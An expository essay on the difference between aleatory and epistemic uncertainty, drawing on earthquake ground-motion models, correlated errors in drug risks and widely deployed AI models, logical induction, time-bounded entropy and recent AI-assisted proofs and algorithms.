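Engineers need to know how hard the ground at a site could shake in a given earthquake. Few sites have recorded enough strong earthquakes to estimate this directly, so seismologists have traditionally pooled recordings from geologically similar regions around the world. They fit an average for each magnitude, distance and type of ground, and treat the scatter around that average as aleatory. This assumes that shaking varies as much from one earthquake to the next at a single site as it does across all the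 sites in the database (Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2021, *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models*).

As networks of instruments grew, much of the scatter turned out to repeat. The layers of soil and rock under a site amplify the shaking by a similar amount in every earthquake. The rock between a fault and a town weakens the waves by more or less than the average, and it does so each time. Some fault systems also regularly release more energy than others. Newer models therefore divide each recording's difference from the global average into four parts:

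difference = source effect + path effect + site effect + remaining scatter.

Seismologists treat doubt about the three repeating effects as epistemic, because more recordings would reduce it. Only the remaining scatter still counts as aleatory.

Lin and colleagues (2011), in *Repeatable source, site, and path effects on the standard deviation*, measured the effects with recordings of 64 shallow earthquakes at 285 sites in Taiwan. Predicting for a single known site made the standard deviation of the scatter 9 to 14 percent smaller. Predicting for a single path between a known source and a known site made it 39 to 47 percent smaller. *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021) cites this study and two later ones for a 60 to 70 percent reduction in variance, the square of the standard deviation, in models that include all three effects. A 65 percent cut in variance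 is a 41 percent cut in standard deviation, which is in line with the single-path result in Taiwan.

The reduction was larger for small earthquakes near the San Jacinto fault in southern California. *Uncertainty, variability, and earthquake physics* reports that removing the repeatable effects from more than 3,200 of them lowered the standard deviation from 0.97 to 0.44 on a natural-logarithm scale. The typical spread fell from a factor of 2.6 above or below the average to a factor of 1.6.

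This greatly changes estimates of rare, violent shaking. If the scatter follows a bell curve on that scale, the chance of shaking more than four times as strong as the global average falls from about 8 percent to less than 0.1 percent at a site whose own average matches the global one. At a site that regularly shakes twice as hard as the global average, the chance would be about 6 percent. The older model gives 8 percent for both, which is about a hundred times too high for the average site and slightly too high for the site that shakes harder.

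Lavrentiadis and colleagues point out that relabelling does not reduce the total uncertainty, because it adds no information. Suppose the scatter around the global average has a variance of 100, and repeatable effects cause 65 of it:

| Model | Aleatory | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Local effects, but no local recordings yet | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Local effects and many local recordings | 35 | near 0 | about 35 |

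An engineer who adopts the newer kind of model for a place without instruments learns that instruments would help, but knows no more about the next earthquake than before.

It is unclear how much further the aleatory part can fall. *Modeling Non-Ergodic Path Effects Using Conditional Generative Model for Fourier Amplitude Spectra* (Lacour, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the scatter left after accounting for source, site and path has a standard deviation of about 0.40 in several parts of the world. This consistency suggests a limit for models that use only locations, magnitudes and distances, though a model with other inputs might do better.

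Researchers sometimes use the word "aleatory" for variability that more information or a better model could reduce. In *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations*, Zhao, Lavrentiadis and Asimaki (2026) trained a model of Los Angeles on simulated earthquakes. The simulations cover 8,358 scenarios, each run with an average of about 84 different patterns of slip along the fault. Zhao and colleagues call the differences between these runs "primary aleatory variability". But the simulator calculates the shaking from the slip pattern, so these differences are random only to a model that does not receive the pattern as an input. With a real fault, nobody knows the pattern in advance. Zhao and colleagues also describe a "secondary aleatory variability", which reflects the limited capacity of their model. They write that a perfect model would,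 in principle, reduce it to zero.

### The dispute over a line fitted to a curve

This secondary variability is a form of approximation error, and researchers disagree about whether such error is aleatoric or epistemic. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to the curve *y* = *x*², the noise had a variance of 0.090 and the approximation error was 0.089.

A review on ICLR Blogposts describes the two sides. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in the class would make after unlimited training. More data can't improve the best straight line, so they would put aleatoric uncertainty at 0.179. Others, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, object that choosing a richer model class also reduces uncertainty. By their definition, only 0.090 is aleatoric. Both figures can be called irreducible because the first definition lets the learner change only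 its data, while the second also lets it change its model class.

Some proposals require epistemic uncertainty to vanish as the amount of data grows without limit. Approximation error does not vanish, so anyone who accepts this requirement and recognises only two kinds of uncertainty has to call that error aleatoric.

There is a good practical reason to prefer the lower figure. If someone averages 100 readings at *x* = 0, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.3 to 0.03, but the best line is still off by one third at that point. This error repeats every time, as a mistake would, so a user who took it for noise would wrongly expect it to cancel out.

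### The chatbot that can ask a question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the weather in Portland. Of the people who ask this, 70 percent mean the city in Oregon and 30 percent mean the one in Maine. The chatbot has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which city the user means, which it could eliminate by asking.

The ICLR Blogposts review presents two ways to classify this uncertainty. If the input is the conversation so far, even a perfect predictor would remain unsure, because nothing in the conversation identifies the city. By that reasoning the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the user's reply would create a different input with less of it. But the chatbot can reduce the uncertainty by getting that reply, which makes it epistemic.

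According to the review, a new input does not always create a new prediction problem. Adding a column for location to a table of house sales does create one, because the table becomes a different kind of input. A chatbot accepts any text both before and after the reply, so the reply extends the conversation without changing the problem.

Researchers do not always notice the conflict. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* criticises a 2024 paper by Hou and colleagues that classifies the uncertainty in ambiguous questions as aleatoric, because it comes from the data, but then proposes to reduce it by asking the user what they meant.

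### Three views of what the labels mean

None of this is surprising under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, which depends on whether the modeler sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. The review reads them as concluding that the modeler chooses the label to tell others which uncertainties he or she intends to reduce. A coin toss is aleatoric for a referee and epistemic for an engineer with a high-speed camera. The chatbot's uncertainty is epistemic while it can still ask about Portland, and becomes aleatoric when it decides to stop asking and answer. If it later thinks of another useful question, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again.

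This definition describes how people use the words, but it makes the label depend on how observant the modeler is. Before 2004, hardly anyone who tossed a coin knew that the starting side mattered. By this definition, the uncertainty they could have removed just by looking at the starting side was aleatory for them. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* defines epistemic uncertainty more strictly, as whatever uncertainty an available experiment could reduce, so modelers who overlook an experiment can get the label wrong. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing predictors of different ability, since a more capable predictor may notice experiments that others miss.

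The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The physicist E. T. Jaynes also treated probabilities as descriptions of what someone knows, and argued that the probability of heads is not a physical property of a coin, because the result depends on how the coin is thrown. On this view, a coin toss involves the same kind of uncertainty before the throw, during the flight, and after the coin has landed and is covered by a hand. Similarly, the chatbot lacks a fact about its user, and the 70 percent reflects the information it does have.

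De Finetti also explained how someone who rejects objective chances can still learn from experience. Suppose a person thinks the order of heads and tails in an indefinitely long series of tosses carries no information. De Finetti proved that this person must assign the same probabilities as someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The SSHAC earthquake committee cited this theorem to support separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. The National Academies review panel found the theorem irrelevant because it shows how to combine the two, not how to tell them apart in practice.

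Treating all uncertainty as ignorance means that a prediction's uncertainty can never be misclassified. But it groups a coin that has landed and been covered with one that has yet to be tossed, although the covered coin's result is much easier to find out. Quantum events are a harder case for this view because there may be no missing fact to learn.

Others hold that chances are objective features of the world. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) describe the frequentist school, which treats probabilities as stable long-run frequencies. They suggest that most people have both intuitions, and use the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as an example. The planners did not know whether bin Laden was inside, which was a matter of fact, while the success of a raid seemed more like a matter of chance.

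The coin partly supports the objective view. Heads came up in 50.0 percent of the 350,757 tosses, and would have done so whatever anyone believed. If a person's throws are spread over many of Keller's thin stripes, about half the throws will land heads, almost regardless of the exact spread. A stable frequency can therefore arise even though the launch determines each result.

But the frequency describes a group of tosses, and every toss belongs to many groups. Suppose the person with the 60.1 percent rate tosses a coin that starts heads up. The chance of heads is 50.0 percent among all tosses, 50.8 percent among those that started heads up, and about 60 percent among this person's tosses that started heads up. If the launch is known, the chance is 0 or 100 percent. All of these can be objective, but someone has to choose among them, and the natural choice is the narrowest group that the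 available information can identify. The chatbot's 70 percent is likewise a true frequency among users, even though this user already has one city in mind. So an objective chance also depends on the inputs, except perhaps in quantum physics.

For the coin and the chatbot, all three views lead to the same probabilities and the same next step, which is to measure the throw or ask the user. They differ mainly in their name for the uncertainty before that step.

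### When the label affects a decision

The National Academies panel showed that the choice of label can do damage. Suppose a regulator is considering a power plant, and there are ten equally plausible theories about the nearby faults. Under nine of them, the yearly chance of dangerous shaking is 1 in 10,000. Under the tenth, it is 1 in 100. An analyst who treats the choice of theory as epistemic reports ten separate estimates, with a mean of about 11 in 10,000 and a median of 1 in 10,000. Another analyst treats the variety of faults as randomness within the model and reports a single estimate of 11 in 10,000, which is both the mean and the median. If the regulator's rule uses the median, the plant looks eleven times safer in the first analysis, although both analysts have the same information.

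The mean is the same whether the uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic, so the panel considered it the right basis for a decision if little new information is likely to arrive during the life of the plant. If research may change the estimate, the regulator should also consider how far it could move. An estimate that rises above the legal limit can force an expensive rebuild, whereas one that falls usually saves much less. It therefore matters how much of today's uncertainty someone might resolve before the plant closes, which is close to the original meaning of "epistemic" but adds a time limit.

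### Independent and shared errors

The label also matters when a prediction covers many cases. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug, and each independently has a 1 percent risk of harm. On average 10 will be harmed, give or take about 3. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that the drug harms everyone who takes it, and that otherwise it harms no one. The average is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

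A single patient has no reason to prefer one drug to the other, since the risk is 1 percent in both cases. A health service does, because 1,000 injuries at once would overwhelm its hospitals. It can also protect itself much better against the second drug by testing it on one volunteer first. That test would show what the drug does to everyone, whereas testing the first drug on one volunteer would show almost nothing about the other 999 patients.

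Most real cases lie in between. A trial might leave doctors unsure whether a drug harms 0.5 percent of patients or 1.5 percent, with equal chances. If *n* patients take a drug whose rate of harm *p* is uncertain, the variance in the number harmed is

*n* E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + *n*² Var(*p*).

The part due to individual luck grows in proportion to the number of patients, while the part due to doubt about the rate grows with its square. In the table, each range is one standard deviation:

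| | 1,000 patients | 1 million patients |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% risks | 10 ± 3 | 10,000 ± 100 |
| Rate is either 0.5% or 1.5% | 10 ± 6 | 10,000 ± 5,000 |
| 1% chance of harming everyone | 0 or 1,000 | 0 or 1 million |

With 1,000 patients, individual luck still accounts for much of the uncertainty about the middle drug, but with a million, nearly all of it comes from not knowing the rate.

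Epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other, and an analyst who treats it as ordinary randomness may miss the dependence. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider this one of the main reasons to identify epistemic uncertainty correctly. For example, if a pump fails 1 percent of the time and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both will be out of action 1 time in 10,000. If the 1 percent is instead the chance of a design flaw that stops both pumps, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100, and the backup does not reduce the risk.

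Even the statistics used to describe random events contain some epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues note that engineers estimate the wind loads on a building from historical records. The wind in any one year is random, but an error in the estimated average affects the calculation for every year and every building designed with it.

Aleatoric errors often average out and epistemic ones often do not, but there are exceptions on both sides. Suppose someone tosses 1,000 coins and covers them all. Uncertainty about how they landed is entirely epistemic, but the errors are independent, so a guesser can be confident of about 500 heads, give or take 16. Conversely, seismologists classify an earthquake's unexplained overall strength as aleatory, but an unusually strong earthquake shakes every building in a city harder at the same time. Whether errors average out depends on whether the cases share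 a cause. Ignorance about a rule, a rate or a design usually affects every case to which that rule, rate or design applies.

### One AI model in millions of decisions

An AI model in wide use is a design of this kind. Suppose hospitals use one model to read 10 million X-rays a year, and its developers expect it to misread 1 percent of them. If the errors were independent and the 1 percent were exact, the model would make 100,000 errors a year, give or take about 300. If the true rate were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 percent, it would make about 50,000 or 150,000 errors, and reading more X-rays would not bring the total closer to the forecast.

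The errors may also affect the same kind of patient. A model that learned nothing about a rare fracture might miss it in every hospital. Doctors make mistakes too, but because they trained in different places, one may recognise a fracture that another missed. *JUCAL* compares epistemic uncertainty to hearing contradictory diagnoses from several doctors. A patient who hears them at least knows that something is wrong. Copies of the same model would tend to agree even when they were wrong, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

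Asking one model the same question many times has a similar weakness. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and a majority vote over 100 answers removes much of that randomness. But the vote does not correct an error the model learned in training, and may make the wrong answer look more reliable.

One correction can fix a shared error everywhere, much as one volunteer was enough to test the second drug. Checking a random sample of 10,000 X-rays against confirmed diagnoses would measure the error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, easily enough to distinguish 0.5 from 1.5 percent. But the sample can reveal only flaws that affect the X-rays in it. This year's test would miss the model's failures on images from a new scanner that every hospital buys next year.

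## Uncertainty that computation alone can remove

Removing computational uncertainty, such as doubt about a digit of pi, requires no new facts. By contrast, measuring a coin's launch, recording earthquakes at a site and asking a chatbot user about Portland all supply facts the predictor did not have.

You can know exactly what program a computer is running and still be unsure what it will output. Its input might depend on a coin toss you did not see. Or you might know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, for instance if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use this example to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and add that most practical questions involve both.

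### Why probability theory does not allow doubt about pi

In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists this among the axioms for assigning probabilities to sentences. Anyone who is certain of the rules of arithmetic must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of pi.

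Garrabrant and colleagues show that the rules of probability don't allow uncertainty about a digit of pi. If *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7, so a reasoner who follows the rules must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument requires the reasoner to give a probability of zero that it is. An ordinary person would say 10 percent, which breaks the rules in either case.

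The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out a practical absurdity in this. Someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute the digit first to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize (quoted in Hacking, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, 1967, reprinted 2012).

De Finetti and others defended the rules of probability by arguing that people whose probabilities break them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose you are willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the trillionth digit of pi is even. A bookie who has computed the digit can choose the winning side and take 50 cents from you. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that allowing such bets makes the test far too strict, because the bookie only has to know one logical fact that you don't.

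A bookie who had peeked at a covered coin could take your 50 cents just as easily, and few people would call you irrational for losing that bet. The usual reply, that the coin could have turned out differently and the digit could not, is true but doesn't help someone who has to name a price before doing the calculation.

### Early attempts at a repair

The mathematician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker version of the rules for reasoners with limited abilities. Hacking suggested another in 1967, which requires a person to give *B* at least the probability of *A* only once they have worked out that *A* implies *B*. Until then, they may treat the two as unconnected.

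Suppose a student checks whether a logical formula with two variables is always true by trying all four combinations of true and false. After the formula comes out true for three of them, the student can reasonably be more confident than at the start, but has to be certain only after it comes out true for the fourth. Hacking's version allows this gradual change, which the standard theory does not.

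But a rule that applies only after a proof gives no guidance before it. It allows a probability of either 10 or 90 percent for an unknown digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. In a 2014 paper, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed amount. This seems to make the conjecture more likely, but it is unclear how much more.

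### Logical induction as a betting market

Garrabrant and colleagues' answer, logical induction, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50 percent means anyone can buy the share from the reasoner, or sell it to the reasoner, for 50 cents that day.

Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets new prices. Computer programs called traders then buy and sell at those prices. The reasoner passes the test if no efficient trader can win an unlimited amount over time while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task, such as *n*² or *n*³.

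Suppose the reasoner prices a share in "this digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents, for one digit after another. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells a share for every digit would gain an average of 5 cents on each, and the profits would grow without limit. To pass the test, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents. If a fast way to predict the digits existed, traders would use it, and the reasoner's prices would eventually have to reflect those predictions.

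The same pressure keeps related beliefs roughly consistent. A program that outputs a single number cannot output both 0 and 1. If shares in those two outcomes together cost more than $1, a trader can sell both and never pay out more than $1. The reasoner must learn to avoid such prices even before anyone has run the program. Each price must also eventually settle, because if it kept swinging, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high.

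This test is weaker than de Finetti's because a bookie who has computed one digit can still win one bet, although no efficient strategy can keep winning without limit. The shorter *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve features people have wanted from such a reasoner, including calibration and trust in its own future beliefs. The researchers designed the method around only two of these, that a computer can run it and that traders cannot exploit it, and proved that the other ten follow.

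The method is mainly of theoretical interest. Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical because it wastes computing power and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that might be. We cannot use it today to work out how much Zhang's result should raise anyone's confidence in the twin prime conjecture. It does prove that a computer could in principle follow rules that give sensible probabilities to statements it has not yet worked out.

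### What calculation cannot add

There is a strict limit on what a reasoner can learn about the world by analysing data. Let *W* be the fact of interest, *X* the data collected about it, and *Y* the result of any processing of *X*. The data-processing inequality is

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*),

where *I* is again mutual information. Suppose a sensor reports how a covered coin has landed and is right 90 percent of the time. One reading gives 0.53 bits of information about the coin. However intelligent the analyst, no processing of that reading can give more.

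The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and automatic systems have microseconds to decide which ones to keep. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) describe this case in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* and call data collection "largely irreversible", since later analysis cannot recover information that the detectors never captured.

A related rule is that applying a fixed procedure to data can never increase its entropy. This seems to conflict with the success of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess better than any human from the rules alone. Mathematicians likewise discover theorems by reasoning from axioms they already have. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call this an apparent paradox because, by the standard measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

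Their explanation is that the standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. If you learn that two prime numbers multiply to 8,633, your uncertainty about them is zero by Shannon's measure, because only one pair fits. You would still need to do some divisions to find that they are 89 and 97. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a reasonable time.

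The inequality limits how much anyone can learn about the world from the data, but a reasoner with limited time usually falls far short of that limit. Calculation brings the reasoner closer to it without violating the inequality, as Clairaut's did with the old sightings of Halley's comet.

### Entropy for an observer with limited time

To measure the uncertainty that remains for such a reasoner, Finzi and colleagues define time-bounded entropy. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the possible data within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

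program length + average surprise,

both in bits. The average surprise under the chosen program is the time-bounded entropy. Its length, which they call "epiplexity", measures how much structure the observer has to learn in order to predict that well.

The length matters because a program could otherwise contain a copy of the data and appear to predict it perfectly. If the time limit is long enough to calculate the first million digits of pi, the best program is a short one that does so, and the time-bounded entropy is zero. If the limit is too tight for the calculation, a short program can do no better than give each possible digit a probability of one tenth, which leaves 3.32 bits of uncertainty per digit. Storing the digits in a table would remove this uncertainty but lengthen the program by about as many bits.

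The definition is not much use for a single digit, because almost any program is longer than the 3.32 bits of uncertainty in the digit. It measures the unpredictability of a large body of data, whereas logical induction assigns a probability to an individual statement.

### A million bits from a seed of 256

A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed calculation to expand a short random string, called a seed, into a long string of random-looking bits. Suppose it expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, so there are at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. An observer with unlimited computing power therefore has at most 256 bits of uncertainty about the output.

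Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is almost the full million bits for an observer limited to polynomial time. A good generator's output passes every efficient test for randomness, so no efficient program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. The calculation has added nearly 999,744 bits of uncertainty for this observer without raising the Shannon entropy.

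The difference becomes clearer once the observers have seen part of the output. After 300 bits, almost certainly only one seed still fits. The unlimited observer can find it by trying them all, and then knows everything that follows:

| Observer | Uncertainty at the start (bits) | Uncertainty about the rest after seeing 300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | 256 | Almost 0 |
| Polynomial time | About 1,000,000 | About 999,700 |
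| Polynomial time, and knows the seed | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the observer already has all the information needed to predict the other 999,700 bits, but a computer that tested a billion billion seeds every second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. An ensemble of neural networks would presumably measure the uncertainty about these bits as purely aleatoric.

The theorem covers generators with ever longer seeds, because "polynomial time" describes how the work grows as seeds get longer. Applying it to 256-bit seeds is therefore a practical judgement. The theorem also assumes that good generators exist, which they do if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate, but no efficient method can reverse them except in a negligible share of cases. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

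### Three rules that a network tried to learn

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Researchers started from random rows of 64 cells and applied a rule 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using 100 million tokens of examples for each of three rules. The first row determines the last, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty under any of the three rules.

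| Rule | What happens to the row | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Moves sideways in a regular way | The model quickly learned to predict it |
| 30 | Becomes a disordered pattern | The model made no progress |
| 54 | Forms shapes that travel and collide | The model kept improving slowly with more computation |

Rule 15 is easy because each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps, the reversals cancel out and the row has moved 48 places. Rule 30 is just as simple to write down, but the model found no shortcut for it.

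The results depend on the predictor as well as the rule. An ordinary program could apply rule 30 to the row with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, in much less than a second. The last row was unpredictable only for a network that had to predict it without working through the steps. In a separate test with just 8 steps of rule 30, a network learned to predict the last row as well as possible. When it had to predict the first row from the last, its error stayed above the lowest possible level.

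For rule 54, one network predicted the last row directly, while another generated the rows in between first. The direct method worked better with little computing power. Above a certain amount, the step-by-step method suddenly did better, probably because that network had learned the rule itself and could apply it repeatedly.

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues had models predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with the first *h* starting cells hidden. The models' error eventually settled at *h* bits, one for each hidden cell, and the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with *h*. Computation could remove all the uncertainty except what came from the hidden cells.

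### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. By 2016 computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but mathematicians could only say that the conjecture was probably true. That year, Garrabrant and colleagues used it as an example of a statement with "quite a bit of evidence" but no proof.

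On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day.

The communities had to rule out several kinds of mistake. Experts had already vetted the Lean version of Riemann's conjecture, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks covered all 175,187 files and found no assumptions beyond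 Lean's three standard axioms.

Settling this question required no new observations of the world. Its answer had always followed from the axioms of mathematics, and people remained uncertain for 167 years because the argument was hard to find. Checking the argument took about a day.

Knowing that a statement is true is also different from understanding why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers. Its second version, dated November 22, is 265 pages long and still derives the proof's main inequality from thirteen assumptions that it does not fully prove. For Rubinstein's readers, computation had removed the doubt about Riemann's conjecture before anyone could explain in familiar terms why it is true.

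AI solved another famous problem that autumn. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had written out its results in full in Lean.

### Questions that no calculation settles

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

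Unlimited thinking would not remove uncertainty about a statement that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for such a statement converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A reasoner could adopt a new axiom that proves or disproves the statement, but would need some reason to believe that axiom.

A reasoner can sometimes be nearly certain of a statement it will never prove. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a million times and writes down the results. Almost certainly, no program at least 100 bits shorter than this record could print it, because the chance that one exists is less than 1 in 10³⁰. But Gregory Chaitin proved that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can prove that a particular string has no shorter program. Finzi and colleagues note that this length is often no more than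 a few thousand bits.

Few practical questions are undecidable. A computer could in principle answer any question about a fixed, finite calculation, including whether a given program will stop within a billion steps. More often, the obstacle is that the calculation would take too much time or memory.

A logical formula with 300 true-or-false variables may or may not have a combination of values that makes the whole formula true. Checking every combination could take 2³⁰⁰ attempts (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No increase in hardware could make that approach work, so a more intelligent reasoner would have to find a better one.

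In some cases, mathematicians have proved that no good shortcut exists. If we extend chess to boards of any size, for example, the number of steps needed to work out who can win from a given position grows exponentially with the board's size. But proofs like this are rare. For logical formulas in general, nobody knows a method much faster than trying every combination, and nobody has proved that there isn't one.

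### Two hardness conjectures that turned out to be false

Computer scientists often deal with this gap by assuming that a problem is as hard as it looks and working out what follows. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³. Decades of research had failed to lower either exponent, and many results in computer science relied on the assumption that nobody ever would.

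*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean.

The improvement has almost no practical value so far. For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves about 1 percent of the steps, even ignoring the overhead of a more complicated method. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. But the assumptions ruled out any improvement of this kind, so even a tiny one refuted them.

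Nearly all the ideas needed had been published years earlier. The new algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other identities, without success. Between 2010 and 2020, researchers had also shown how to turn 3SUM and the shortest-routes problem into a question about finding triangles in a network, in order to argue that the triangle problem must be hard. Once Claude had found a faster way to solve a version of the triangle problem, their work also provided faster methods for the other two.

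This weakens the argument that a problem must be hard because many related problems have resisted improvement. The problems shared an obstacle, so the failures were not independent evidence, and a single discovery led to faster methods for most of them. Researchers had also proved that certain restricted types of algorithm could never beat *n*² or *n*³ steps. Those proofs are still correct, but they do not cover the new algorithm.

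Other hardness assumptions have not been refuted. Alman and Vassilevska Williams' method does not help with logical formulas, and no one knows whether any algorithm for them can take substantially fewer than 2ⁿ steps in the worst case.

### Cryptography and P versus NP

Much of the internet's security depends on assumptions of this kind. With the usual form of public-key encryption, an eavesdropper who has the encrypted message and the public key has enough information to determine the original message. The eavesdropper's uncertainty is therefore computational, and the message stays secret only while nobody can finish the calculation.

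On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They are withholding their methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public.

The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics, and the companies say the findings do not affect them. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the middle of 2027. But cryptographers trust the newer standards, as they trusted the older ones, because many capable people have tried and failed to break them. Anthropic and OpenAI describe this as the normal way for a system to earn trust. Those failures are good evidence that a system can withstand attackers of similar ability,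 but weaker evidence that it can withstand a much more capable AI.

The most general question about hardness, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time, and it is still open. If the answer is yes, one-way functions cannot exist, and an efficient observer could predict almost all of the million pseudorandom bits after seeing the first few hundred. Finding a mathematical proof of a given length would also take at most polynomially more time than checking one. If the answer is no, encryption could still be unsafe, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in the cases people use.

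## How much can be inferred from data already in hand

Observations rarely settle a question about the world as completely as a proof settles a mathematical one. They make some explanations more probable than others, and someone has to think of an explanation before anyone can judge how probable it is. A more intelligent reasoner could therefore learn more from existing data, either by judging the known explanations more accurately or by thinking of one that nobody had considered.

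### Evidence in bits

Bayes' rule shows how data change the odds between two competing explanations, A and B:

odds after = odds before × *P*(data | A) / *P*(data | B).

The base-2 logarithm of the last fraction is the evidence for A over B, in bits. One bit doubles the odds, and ten bits multiply them by about a thousand.

Suppose one coin in a million has two heads and the rest are fair. You pick a coin at random and toss it repeatedly. A two-headed coin always lands heads, while a fair coin does so half the time, so each head doubles the odds that the coin has two heads, which is 1 bit of evidence. The base-2 logarithm of a million is 19.9, so 20 heads in a row bring the odds to about even. Ten more would raise them to about a thousand to one, but a single tail would show that the coin is fair.

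Some data cannot favour either of two competing hypotheses. A mechanical coin flipper at Harvard can repeat a launch that lands a fair coin heads up. Even thirty million heads in a row from that launch would not distinguish a fair coin from a two-headed one, because either would land heads every time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the flips provide 0 bits of evidence. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. In 1905, for example, Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory and Albert Einstein's special relativity predicted the same results for the experiments of the day.

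When the data fit competing explanations equally well, only the prior odds can favour one of them, and people usually base those odds on simplicity. One formal method represents each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its prior probability for every extra bit of length. A hypothesis that is 20 bits longer than its rival then has prior odds of about a million to one against it. This rule is reasonable, but it is an assumption about the world, and the same data would fit a world in which it was wrong.

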